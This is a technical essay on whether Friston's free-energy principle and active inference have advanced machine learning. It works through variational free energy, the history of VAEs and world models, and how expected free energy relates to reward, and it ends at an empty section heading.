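# Has the free-energy principle contributed to progress in machine learning?

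## What the free-energy principle says and what is disputed

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free-energy principle about twenty years ago to explain the brain. It holds that one can describe any system that persists in its environment, whether a bacterium or a human brain, as minimising variational free energy. This quantity is an upper bound on surprise, which measures how improbable the system's observations are under a model of their causes. The principle led to active inference, a theory of agents that perceive by minimising variational free energy and choose actions by minimising a related score, expected free energy. Some proponents want engineers to build artificial intelligence on that theory.

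Researchers disagree about whether the free-energy principle has advanced machine learning. Critics say it has produced no AI system that can compete with the field's best. Proponents point to game-playing agents such as AXIOM (from the company VERSES), methods that make an agent explore, and alternative ways of training neural networks.

Friston argued the case in London on 12 May 2026 in a debate with Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford (British Neuroscience Association, *AI and the Brain 2026*, 2026). *What is Fundamental Intelligence?*, a newsletter article, paraphrases their exchange. Summerfield objected that the most transformative AI systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo, come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise accumulated reward. Friston replied that reward is secondary and reflects prior beliefs about the states an agent prefers.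 He allowed that maximising reward might be enough for engineering, a large concession where machine learning is concerned, but not for understanding intelligence. The audience voted for Summerfield's view. Summerfield also gave Friston some credit, saying that for nineteen of the twenty years in which Friston had called the brain a generative model, everyone thought the position eccentric, "and then large language models happened".

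Some proponents admit to disappointment with the principle. Maxwell Ramstead, co-founder of the company Noumenal Labs, promised in the abstract in the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) to explain what the principle is good for and where it "has yet to live up to the hype".

### Surprise and variational free energy

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) illustrates this with a farmer who can see the crop but not the quality of the soil. The farmer's model has a prior, which is the probability of each soil quality before the harvest, and a likelihood, which is the probability of each yield on each kind of soil. Sampling from the model produces imaginary harvests. Bayes' rule uses the model to compute the posterior, which is the probability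 of each soil quality given an actual harvest.

Let s be the hidden state and o the observation. The surprise of o is −ln p(o), its negative log probability under the model, measured in nats. An observation that the model treats as certain has zero surprise, and less probable observations have higher surprise. This quantity depends on the model and has little to do with the everyday feeling of surprise. The same thermometer reading can have high surprise under one model and almost none under another.

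Computing p(o) exactly means adding up the contributions of every possible hidden state. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives a sense of the cost: a small model with 80 parameters, each able to take ten values, requires a sum of 10^80 terms. Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. One picks a trial distribution q(s), a guess about the hidden state, and scores it:

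F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

This is the variational free energy. E_q stands for an average over hidden states, weighted by the guess, and p(o,s) is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, both of which the model supplies. Since p(o,s) also equals p(s|o) multiplied by p(o), the score splits into two parts:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The average in this second formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the guess from the true posterior, which is never negative and is zero only when the two match. The remaining term, −ln p(o), is the surprise. F is therefore never less than the surprise, and lowering F by changing the guess brings the guess closer to the posterior. Gershman (2019) points out in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* that machine-learning researchers know the same quantity, with its sign reversed, as the evidence lower bound (ELBO),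 and that they had it before Friston took it up. The name "free energy" comes from a resemblance to thermodynamic free energy, but Gottwald and Braun warn that the two are different quantities.

For example, a machine with a warning lamp may be either sound or faulty, with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The lamp lights with probability 0.1 if the machine is sound and 0.9 if it is faulty. The overall probability that it lights is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the surprise when it does is −ln 0.26, or 1.35 nats. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probabilities are then 0.31 for sound and 0.69 for faulty.

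Suppose an observer guesses probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. Then F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.08) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.18) = 1.43 nats, where 0.08 and 0.18 are the two products in the sum above. The gap of 0.08 nats between F and the surprise is the divergence of the guess from the posterior.

A third way of writing F is as complexity plus inaccuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the guess from the prior, and inaccuracy is how poorly the guess accounts for what happened. Here are three guesses about the lit lamp, in nats:

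| Guess (sound / faulty) | Complexity | Inaccuracy | F | Gap above surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.20, the prior | 0.000 | 1.863 | 1.863 | 0.516 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.223 | 1.204 | 1.427 | 0.080 |
| 0.31 / 0.69, the posterior | 0.566 | 0.781 | 1.347 | 0.000 |

If the observer keeps the prior as its guess, complexity is zero but inaccuracy is large. The posterior minimizes the sum of the two, but this still leaves 1.35 nats of free energy. To reduce it further, the observer must change the model or the observation. A dark lamp would have had a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of only 0.30 nats, so the observer could lower free energy by unscrewing the bulb. Any theory that extends free energy from perception to action has to address that shortcut.

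### The principle itself

Friston's original argument, as given in *The free-energy principle* (2010), is that adaptive agents must keep to a limited repertoire of states to survive, and therefore must minimise the long-term average of their surprise. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) explains that an organism cannot know the full distribution of surprising events, so it must minimise something it can compute, and free energy is the proposed substitute.

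Later versions start from physics and cover far more than organisms. Millidge (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, states the claim compactly: it applies to any self-organising system that one can separate statistically from its environment and that maintains itself at a non-equilibrium steady state. De Vries breaks this down into three assumptions:

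- The states of the system and its surroundings change according to a fixed flow plus random noise.
- The probability of finding them in any given configuration stays constant over time, although energy keeps passing through.
- A "Markov blanket" of sensory and control states stands between inside and outside, so that anyone who knew the state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside.

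Under these assumptions, the internal and control states tend to move from improbable configurations towards probable ones, which amounts to gradient descent on surprise. If the theorist also interprets the internal states as encoding a guess q about the outside world, this descent looks like inference by minimising F. De Vries acknowledges that the dynamics do not require this interpretation. Internal states can be mapped to beliefs in more than one way, and for an artificial agent the designer chooses the mapping.

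Gottwald and Braun distinguish models that represent what an agent actually computes from "as if" models, which only reproduce its behaviour. The principle on its own makes an "as if" claim, so it does not imply that a bacterium or a robot contains anything that calculates F.

Friston accepts much of this. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) call the principle "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which no experiment could refute because it is a piece of mathematics. They ask whether such a description is useful and reply that "in itself, the answer is probably no", since nobody can learn to throw a ball from the principle of least action. A physicist can still use that principle to simulate the flight of a particular ball. They hold that the free-energy principle can likewise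 be used to simulate the behaviour of a particular agent once somebody has committed to a generative model for it, which creates a theory that could be false.

### From the principle to algorithms

Two such theories matter most for machine learning, and each needs a good deal that the principle does not supply.

Predictive coding is a scheme in which each layer of a network predicts the layer next to it and learns from local prediction errors. Friston and colleagues derived a version of it by minimising free energy, and Gershman lists the assumptions they needed. The generative model is a hierarchy in which higher levels generate lower ones. Under the guess q, the hidden variables are independent of one another and each has a Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution. A quadratic approximation replaces the free energy, and the system improves its guess by gradient descent, in small downhill steps.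 If any of these assumptions changes, predictive coding may not follow, so Gershman says it is "*not* a generic consequence" of the principle.

Active inference needs different additions because it evaluates plans by observations that have not happened yet. A plan gets a better score in expected free energy if the agent expects it to lead to observations that match the agent's prior preference, a probability distribution over observations that encodes what the agent wants. A plan also scores better for its information gain, which is how much the agent expects the plan to reduce its uncertainty. For example, an agent in charge of the machine with the warning lamp might prefer a steady output but still stop to open the casing, because looking inside would show whether the machine is faulty.

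The prior preference is also the standard answer to the unscrewed bulb and to the similar, better-known "dark room problem", in which an agent that only minimised surprise should shut itself in a dark room and stay there. The usual reply is that an animal does not expect to be in a dark room. In the blog post *What is computational neuroscience?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette tests this reply with an example. An animal that sits still will certainly see no food, while one that goes looking finds food 20 per cent of the time, so sitting still is less surprising. Giving the animal a prior expectation of food sends it out to search, but if it learns from experience, the expectation will fall to match how often it finds food, and the animal will stop searching and starve. If it does not learn, Brette argues, then "prior" is merely a new name for a predefined action.

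Brette's objection is strongest against a theory in which a single model both predicts and motivates. Working active-inference agents commonly avoid the starvation by keeping preferences separate from the predictions that experience corrects. A person or another learning process must then determine what the agent prefers. Summerfield made the same point in London, arguing that if any value can go into the prior, the framework offers no guidance on which to choose.

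Reinforcement learning uses a reward where active inference uses a prior preference. According to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022), the reward signal belongs to the environment, so each new environment has to provide one, whereas an active-inference agent's preferences are part of the agent. The two kinds of agent can otherwise be very similar. Many reinforcement-learning systems contain a world model, a learned model of how the environment responds to actions, and use it to plan or to train a policy, the rule that picks the actions. An active-inference agent uses its generative model for the same purpose. If an active-inference agent learns a task quickly, that model may be the reason, and a reinforcement learner with an equally good world model might have done as well.

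More generally, it is hard to credit the principle for the success of models built on it. In the doctoral thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Millidge observes that every concrete theory derived within the framework requires specific and "ultimately arbitrary" modelling choices, made at a level below the principle itself. A predictive-coding network that trains well is evidence for the choices behind that network, but not for expected free energy as a way to select plans, or for the principle, which would be just as true if the network had failed. A clumsy active-inference robot likewise counts against its designer's model, and perhaps against active inference, but not against the principle. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) similarly identifies generality as the core criticism of the principle but calls active inference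 falsifiable.

### The objections, and what would count as a contribution

People who say that the free-energy principle has done nothing for AI may have any of three claims in mind:

1. No competitive system has come from these ideas.
2. The successes credited to them owe their performance to something else.
3. A principle that is true of everything cannot guide design.

The claim about competitive systems can be checked against published results, and a single good result could overturn it. Millidge, who tried to make active inference work at scale as a doctoral student, wrote in *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024) that it had so far "lacked a clear practical benefit". That judgement carries weight because Millidge contributed to the field, but it predates the results that proponents now cite most. Not every advocate tries to answer it with measurements. De Vries argues at length,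 on engineering grounds, for robots that use one objective and one kind of computation for perception, learning, planning and control. The argument gives engineers a reason to try the approach, but De Vries states that the paper presents no benchmark comparisons, so it offers no evidence yet that the approach outperforms the alternatives.

Millidge's experience also supports the suspicion that the success of active-inference agents came from something other than active inference. Early agents used tables of discrete probabilities to solve small grid-worlds. Millidge replaced the tables with deep neural networks, and the agents then performed about as well as deep reinforcement learning. Millidge concluded that the capacity to scale had come from the networks, since active inference doesn't dictate how to represent the probabilities. Settling such questions requires an ablation, an experiment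 that removes one component of a system to see how much it contributed. If the score holds up without the information-gain term, for example, that term was not the reason for the success. Settling them also requires a fair baseline, meaning a rival method to measure against.

The complaint about generality is philosophical, and its most energetic advocate is Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes grants that a tautology can be valuable. Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry of the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, is a tautology, but physicists who tried to avoid it would keep arriving at it anyway. Byrnes objects that this doesn't happen with the free-energy principle. A thermostat can be described as "predicting" a constant room temperature and making the prediction come true. But an engineer who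 thinks of it as a feedback controller can immediately say what happens if the spring sticks, or if two thermostats control one heater, while the language of prediction makes these questions harder to answer. Byrnes once designed an unusually complicated control system without having heard of active inference, and doubts that knowing about it would have helped.

This is one engineer's testimony, and it shows that the idea is dispensable, not that it is useless to everybody. Other readers pushed back in the comments on *Why I'm not into the free energy principle*. One said that most of the complaints apply equally to Hamiltonian mechanics, a very general reformulation of classical physics that nobody calls worthless. Byrnes answered that anyone working on practical problems in physics soon needs Hamiltonian mechanics, and asked for a single claim about the brain that is obvious with the free-energy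 principle and obscure without it. Another defender conceded that the principle seems to add very little to reinforcement learning, saying that its advocates are trying to work out how mind arises from matter and are not very interested in building better agents.

Byrnes's argument is narrower than its title suggests. Byrnes argues that machine-learning researchers can do without the claim that everything that persists must minimise variational free energy. Byrnes does not object to the hypothesis that part of the brain performs approximate Bayesian inference, or to calculations that include a term labelled "variational free energy", which those researchers encounter constantly. The objection that the principle is true of everything also doesn't apply to active inference, since an agent that chooses plans by expected free energy behaves differently from one that does not. And somebody might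 get the idea for a good algorithm even from an empty principle, so the claim about competitive systems could be false even if the complaint about generality is correct.

"Contribution" can also mean three things. The most demanding sense is a working agent or network, built on these ideas, that does something better or with fewer resources than its rivals. A less demanding sense is a reusable method. Engineers might adopt a way of rewarding exploration, or a local learning rule, without the rest of the theory. The third sense is an explanation of methods that other people found independently. Even Millidge credits active inference with illuminating how choosing actions resembles Bayesian inference, while adding that in machine learning "theory is a poor guide to empirical success".

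Summerfield's remark about large language models belongs, at most, under explanation. Those models generate text from learned probabilities, and Friston had long said that brains work by generating predictions. This resemblance might mean that Friston is right about brains, but it would count as a contribution to machine learning only if the framework explained something about the models that their builders had not already understood, or if it had influenced those builders. Whether it influenced them depends on who was using free energy in machine learning, and when.

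## Where machine learning's free-energy methods came from

Machine-learning researchers were minimising variational free energy about a decade before Friston applied it to the brain, and Friston's papers credit them. The inventors of the variational autoencoder, a widely used type of generative neural network, drew on the same earlier work and did not cite Friston. Exploration by information gain and learned world models are also older than active inference, and the best-known collaboration between machine-learning and active-inference researchers came after the main methods existed.

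### Description lengths and the Helmholtz machine

The free-energy method comes from statistical physics. Friston notes in the 2010 review that physicists introduced it to turn difficult integrals into easier optimisation problems. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp used it in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* to counter overfitting, where a network fits its training examples too closely and predicts new ones badly.

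Hinton and van Camp imagined a sender who must transmit the correct answers for a set of training cases to a receiver who can see only the inputs. The sender trains a network, transmits its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes), and then transmits a correction for each case. The best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Precise weights take many bits to send, so Hinton and van Camp gave each weight a bell-curve distribution Q instead of one exact value, and assumed that sender and receiver had agreed on a prior distribution P. The sender uses random bits to pick an exact value from Q and transmits that value. Once the receiver has recovered the correct answers, it can rerun the learning algorithm, work out Q, and so recover the random bits as well. Subtracting these recovered bits from the message length leaves a net length for each weight equal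 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P.

With w for the weights, the total is

cost = E_Q[ln Q(w) − ln P(w)] + E_Q[cost of the corrections]

This is complexity plus inaccuracy, so it is variational free energy with the network's weights as the hidden state. Hinton and van Camp used the term "free energy" only for a refinement in which the prior is a mixture of several bell curves. The coding cost then has the same form as the Helmholtz free energy of a physical system, expected energy minus entropy, so they could simplify it with a result from statistical mechanics.

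They tried the method on one task, predicting how effective a peptide molecule would be from 128 measurements. They had 105 training cases for a network with 521 weights. On a scale where guessing the average scores 1.0, the error was 0.286, against 0.967 with no penalty on the weights and 0.317 with ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights. The gain over weight decay was small, and they called the results preliminary. They also reported that the network with the lowest free energy had almost all its weights equal and was useless for prediction, so they phased in the penalty on the weights gradually to avoid it.

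Dayan, Hinton and colleagues applied free energy to a model of perception in *The Helmholtz Machine* (1995). A generative model can usually produce the same pattern in exponentially many ways, which makes it impractical to fit the model exactly, so they used a network with two sets of connections. The top-down set is the generative model, which turns hidden causes into imaginary inputs. The bottom-up set is a recognition model, which estimates the causes of a real input and so supplies q. The name honours Hermann von Helmholtz, who described perception as relying on internal models and also invented the thermodynamic free energy. Gottwald and Braun point out that Helmholtz never connected the two ideas, and credit the 1995 network with doing so.

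Hinton, Dayan and two colleagues trained such networks with the wake-sleep algorithm. In the wake phase, the recognition model infers the causes of real data, and the generative model learns to reproduce the data from them. In the sleep phase, the generative model generates simulated data, and the recognition model learns to recover the causes that produced it. The two phases optimize different objectives, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to reduce free energy.

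A third paper from Toronto connected free energy to a standard statistical tool. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which dates from 1977, fits models with unobserved variables by alternately inferring those variables and adjusting the model's parameters. In *A View of the EM Algorithm* (1998), Neal and Hinton showed that both steps increase the same function, which resembles negative free energy. Even a partial step that increases this function is progress, so they could justify a version that updates its guesses about the unobserved variables incrementally instead of working through all the data before each adjustment.

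### What Friston took and what Friston added

In *A theory of cortical responses* (2005), Friston introduced free energy as the function that both steps of EM optimise. He cited the Helmholtz machine and wake-sleep, and thanked Peter Dayan for help in developing the ideas. The 2010 review also cites Neal and Hinton and the 1993 description-length paper. According to a note in its bibliography, the Helmholtz machine introduced the central role of generative models and variational methods in this kind of learning. Mazzaglia and colleagues, who work on active inference, also write that the variational free energy functional originates from variational inference.

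Friston's own contribution in 2005 was a theory of the cortex. In this theory, changes in neural activity carry out inference, the first step of EM, and changes in connection strength carry out learning, the second step. Friston arranged the model as a predictive-coding hierarchy and compared it with the anatomy of the visual system. He drew his evidence from neuroscience, such as the brain's electrical response to an unexpected sound. He was not trying to train better neural networks for engineers, so it is unsurprising that they kept using the earlier sources.

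### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. In the variational version, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and the decoder outputs a probability distribution over inputs. Training maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the data. With o for the input and s for the code, the bound is

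L = E_q[−ln q(s|o) + ln p(o,s)]

Three steps turn this into the free energy of the previous section:

1. Reverse the sign, since a loss is something to minimise. The result, E_q[ln q(s|o) − ln p(o,s)], is F, with the encoder supplying the guess q.
2. Write p(o,s) as the prior p(s) multiplied by the likelihood p(o|s). Then F = E_q[ln q(s|o) − ln p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)], which is complexity plus inaccuracy. Kingma and Welling describe the same two parts as a regulariser and a reconstruction error.
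3. Choose bell curves for the prior and the guess. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the complexity is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) for each number in the code.

Suppose the code is a single number, and the encoder outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for a picture of ten black-or-white pixels. The complexity is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82 nats. If the decoder gives probability 0.9 to the correct colour of each pixel, the inaccuracy is 10 × 0.105 = 1.05 nats. The loss for this picture is the sum of the two, 1.87 nats.

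The match is exact, so proponents are right that a variational autoencoder minimises variational free energy. But knowing the formula is not enough to train one. The average in F depends on the encoder's output, and the usual way to estimate its gradient from random samples is too noisy to be practical. Kingma and Welling solved this by writing the sampled code as s = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a fixed distribution. The randomness then comes from outside the encoder, so backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, can adjust μ and σ directly.

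Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, independently developed much the same method. On test images of handwritten digits, the average surprise (lower is better) was 91.3 nats for wake-sleep, 86.6 for the best version of their method, and about 84.6 for an older type of network, the deep belief network. Kingma and Welling found that their method learned faster than wake-sleep and reached a better solution in every comparison. Wake-sleep already belonged to the free-energy tradition, so the gains over it seem to come from the new way of computing the gradient and from training both models on a single objective.

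The new method also differed from Friston's 2005 scheme, which refines its guess for each input step by step. A trained encoder makes its guess in a single pass, which Rezende and colleagues list among its advantages.

Neither paper cites Friston. Kingma and Welling list 17 references and name wake-sleep as the only other online method they knew of for the same general class of models. Rezende and colleagues cite the Helmholtz machine and, like Friston, thank Dayan, so the title of their section "Free Energy Objective" need not reflect Friston's influence. They also cite Alex Graves's *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), which continues the line of work from 1993 by treating a variational loss as equivalent to a description length. A later tutorial, *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020), derives the autoencoder from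 EM and conventional variational inference, without a theory of the brain.

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, have the same kind of objective. A fixed procedure adds noise to an image in many small steps, and a network learns to reverse them. If s is the whole sequence of noisy images and q is the fixed procedure, the loss is again F. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took the idea from physics and introduced the method in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). Ho, Jain and Abbeel developed the version that made diffusion popular in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). They got better images by deliberately departing from strict free-energy minimisation, dropping the weights that the exact bound puts on the different steps.

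A shared objective is weak evidence of influence, because researchers can arrive at it independently. Anyone who approximates a posterior with a simpler distribution and measures the error by this Kullback–Leibler divergence will end up minimising F, since the rest of the expression for F does not depend on the approximation.

### How far to trust the citations

A missing citation does not prove that there was no influence. According to *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004), Wallace introduced the trick of recovering the random bits in 1990, but the bibliography of Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper does not list him. Hinton and van Camp may have reinvented the trick or picked it up without knowing its source, and the bibliography does not show which. Similarly, Friston's 2005 paper treats EM much as Neal and Hinton had but does not list their paper, which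 appears in the later bibliography.

Researchers also pick up ideas in conversation. Hinton led a research unit at University College London, Friston's university, from 1998 to 2001, and Dayan advised people on both sides. Someone who built a variational autoencoder could easily have heard a talk by Friston and found the general picture encouraging. A citation also doesn't prove that a paper depended on the work it cites, since researchers sometimes cite out of courtesy or to place their work in a field.

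Two groups discovered the variational autoencoder independently, which is better evidence of its origins than any bibliography. Kingma and Welling state that they worked separately from Rezende and colleagues, who state the same, and the two papers appeared within weeks of each other. By 2013 the ingredients were evidently common knowledge among researchers in variational inference. The method would very likely have appeared at about the same time even if Friston had never written about free energy.

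### Exploration by information gain

The idea that an agent should act in order to learn is also older than active inference. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty. With θ for the unknown quantity, the measure is

information gain = E_o[D(p(θ|o) ‖ p(θ))]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the average covers the results that the experiment might produce. In the earlier example of a machine that is faulty with probability 0.2, checking the warning lamp is worth 0.25 nats on average. Opening the casing, which settles the matter, is worth 0.50.

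Jürgen Schmidhuber brought a related idea to neural networks in 1991, with controllers that earn a reward for experiences that improve their model of the world. Rein Houthooft and colleagues combined the two approaches in *VIME* (variational information maximizing exploration, 2016). Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the weights of a network that predicts the effects of its actions. After each step, it receives a bonus equal to the divergence between the updated distribution and the previous one, so it seeks out events it can learn from.

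VIME shares two of the main ingredients of active inference: it seeks information gain, and it fits its distribution over weights by minimising variational free energy. But the VIME paper presents the method as an extension of curiosity-driven reinforcement learning, and its treatment of uncertain weights goes back to Hinton and van Camp. Kingma and Welling later cited VIME in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019). Friston and colleagues had published an account of information gain in active inference in 2015, which could have influenced VIME. But machine learning does not owe the idea of seeking information gain to active inference, since Lindley and Schmidhuber had published it decades earlier.

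### World models and the meeting of the two communities

Researchers in reinforcement learning were training agents with learned models of their environment by about 1990, in work by Schmidhuber and by Richard Sutton. The variational autoencoder later made it practical to learn such models from images. PlaNet, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues released in 2018, extends the autoencoder's loss to a sequence. At time t, with a for the agent's action, the loss is

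F_t = E_q[ln q(s_t) − ln p(s_t|s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})] − E_q[ln p(o_t|s_t)]

PlaNet replaces the autoencoder's fixed prior with a forecast from the previous state and action. Its training loss includes a complexity penalty for revising that forecast after a new image, and an inaccuracy penalty for failing to reconstruct the image. At every step, PlaNet searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. Its successor, Dreamer (2019), instead trains a policy on imagined sequences.

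An active-inference agent could learn its generative model with the same loss. Mazzaglia and colleagues observe that several deep world models resemble active inference in this respect, but their survey's purpose suggests that techniques mostly moved from deep learning to active inference. They wanted to show how deep learning could help active inference handle large or continuous environments, a task they considered unfeasible without adequate models.

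The clearest direct contact between the free-energy principle and machine learning came in September 2020, when Hafner, Friston and four co-authors published *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*. They describe an agent and its environment with one joint probability distribution and choose a second distribution as the target. The agent reduces the divergence between the two by updating its beliefs to match the world and by acting to make the world match them. Different choices of target and hidden variables yield familiar objectives, including variational inference, information gain and reward maximisation with a bonus for varied actions. Hafner and colleagues recommend the framework as a common language and a recipe for designing new objectives.

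PlaNet and Dreamer were already public by then, so the collaboration cannot explain their origin. Hafner had also co-written a paper that May on Plan2Explore, an agent that seeks out situations where several learned models disagree, using that disagreement to estimate information gain. The later versions of Dreamer show little sign of a change in direction. DreamerV2 introduced discrete codes and a new way to balance the two sides of the complexity term. DreamerV3, which VERSES later used as a baseline for AXIOM, added techniques for handling many tasks with the same settings. Both still train the policy to maximise reward, with a bonus for randomness in its actions. Neither replaces the reward with a prior preference or chooses plans by expected free energy. Hafner may have found the joint framework useful for thinking about agents, but it is hard to identify a component of Dreamer that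 came from it.

### Is unification a contribution?

Proponents can accept this history and reply that bringing separate methods under one principle is valuable in itself. Friston has long pursued this aim. *Hierarchical Models in the Brain* (Friston, 2008) describes a single model that has many standard statistical models as special cases, from simple linear regression to models of noisy signals that change over time. One procedure, dynamic expectation maximisation, can fit them all. A student who understands the general case has less to learn, and a researcher can see which assumptions distinguish the methods.

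Unification can also lead to new methods. Neal and Hinton used a single function to describe EM and explain why incremental versions of it should work. Rezende and colleagues used the variational view to connect their model with denoising autoencoders, which learn to repair corrupted inputs, and to explain that those autoencoders lacked a strict bound on the probability of the data. Both of these useful results relied on variational inference as statisticians and machine-learning researchers already understood it, and neither needed the claim that everything that persists minimises free energy.

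The variational autoencoder, diffusion models, VIME and PlaNet all have well-documented origins outside Friston's free-energy programme. Friston did develop dynamic expectation maximisation as part of that programme, but its users have mostly been people who model brain signals. Deep-learning researchers who need to fit a model of a changing environment generally use descendants of the variational autoencoder.

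A better candidate from reinforcement learning is SMiRL, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, which Glen Berseth and colleagues introduced in 2019. They were inspired by the idea, for which they cite Friston, that living things survive by keeping their surroundings predictable. A SMiRL agent keeps a running model of the states it has visited and receives more reward for states that are more probable under that model. Without any reward for the task itself, SMiRL agents learned to clear rows in Tetris and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling. The principle did prompt a machine-learning method here, but its contribution was modest because SMiRL uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find its policy and depends on an environment that keeps disturbing the agent. The dark room problem also applies to SMiRL, since in a quiet environment the same objective would reward the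 agent for doing nothing.

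## What active inference adds to reinforcement learning in theory

Machine-learning researchers already had variational free energy, information gain and learned world models, so active inference can add to agent design only by combining them, which it does in expected free energy, the score it gives to plans. This improves on agents that choose a fixed sequence of actions by expected reward. Judged by reward, it does not improve on agents that plan how they will respond to what they learn, though that kind of planning quickly becomes computationally demanding.

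### Expected free energy

Let π be a plan, meaning a fixed sequence of actions. Papers on active inference usually call this a "policy", as Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, while in reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Let q(s|π) be the agent's forecast of the hidden state if it follows the plan. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write the score for one future step as

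G(π) = E_q[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o,s)]

The average covers states and observations that the agent expects under the plan, none of which have happened yet. The term p̃(o,s) is a copy of the generative model, biased towards what the agent wants. The usual choice is the prior preference over observations, p̃(o), multiplied by the posterior q(s|o). The score then splits into two parts:

G(π) = −E_q[ln p̃(o)] − E_q[D(q(s|o) ‖ q(s|π))]

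The first part is large if the plan leads to observations the agent does not want. The second is the negative of Lindley's information gain about the hidden state. The agent looks for the plan with the lowest G, so it seeks both preferred observations and informative ones. For a plan of several steps, it adds up the scores for each step.

The same quantity also splits into risk and ambiguity:

G(π) = D(q(o|π) ‖ p̃(o)) + E_q[H(p(o|s))]

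Risk is the divergence between the observations the agent expects and those it prefers. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the observation once the state is known, which measures how noisy the agent's observations would be.

The machine with the warning lamp shows that the two splits agree. The machine is faulty with probability 0.2, and the agent can either check the lamp or open the casing, which settles the matter. Suppose the agent does not care what it sees, so that it gives both possible results of either check a preference of 0.5. In nats:

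| Plan | Preference part | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lamp | 0.693 | 0.248 | 0.120 | 0.325 | 0.445 |
| Open the casing | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.000 | 0.193 |

Expected free energy, G, can be written as the preference part minus the information gain, or as risk plus ambiguity. G is 0.25 nats lower for opening the casing, so the agent prefers that action. In the first form, this is because the agent learns more by opening the casing. In the second, it is because the view inside is never misleading, which outweighs a slightly higher risk.

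Published versions of the score vary. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) includes a third term, novelty, for what the agent would learn about the fixed parameters of its model. It also puts the preference on hidden states instead of observations, which can rank plans differently. It is not obvious that every version follows from one definition, and *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) sets out to formalise that problem.

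### A prior preference is a reward

Suppose an engineer has a reward R(o) for each observation and wants to give it to an active-inference agent. The standard recipe is to make the preference proportional to the exponential of the reward:

p̃(o) = exp(R(o)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms, the preference part of G becomes −E_q[R(o)] + ln Z. Since ln Z is the same for every plan, ranking plans by this part alone means ranking them by expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, notes that the preference encourages goal-directed behaviour here exactly as in control as inference, a method from reinforcement learning described below.

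The recipe leaves one number to choose. The engineer can divide the reward by a temperature τ before taking the exponential, which makes the preference sharper when τ is small and flatter when τ is large. Then

τ × G(π) = −E_q[R(o)] − τ × (information gain) + constant

Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change which plan is best, so τ is the weight on exploration. For example, 0.69 nats of information are worth 0.69 units of reward when τ = 1, but only 0.069 when τ = 0.1. Nuijten and de Vries (2026) make this explicit in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, although part of their agent's appeal is that it has no separate exploration weight to tune. They set τ to 1 and use a reward that separates the goal from everything else by about 7 nats. They expect the right scale to change on larger problems, because information gain grows with the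 number of dimensions in the model and the preference does not.

Active inference measures both reward and information in nats, which gives the engineer a natural starting value for weighting one against the other. But the engineer still has to decide how many nats a goal is worth. Expected free energy therefore differs less than proponents often suggest from the exploration bonuses of reinforcement learning, which they call "ad hoc" and whose weight someone has to choose for each task.

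Active inference also gives little guidance on what the agent's goal should be. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, complain that researchers have paid this question hardly any attention. When researchers run active-inference agents in reinforcement-learning environments, they commonly treat the reward signal as another observation and set the agent to prefer high values of it. Torresan and colleagues compared four kinds of preference in a small grid-world. Agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how the environment worked. Designers of reward functions face the same trade-off, so specifying preferences instead of rewards has not removed any of the design work.

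### The prize and the cue

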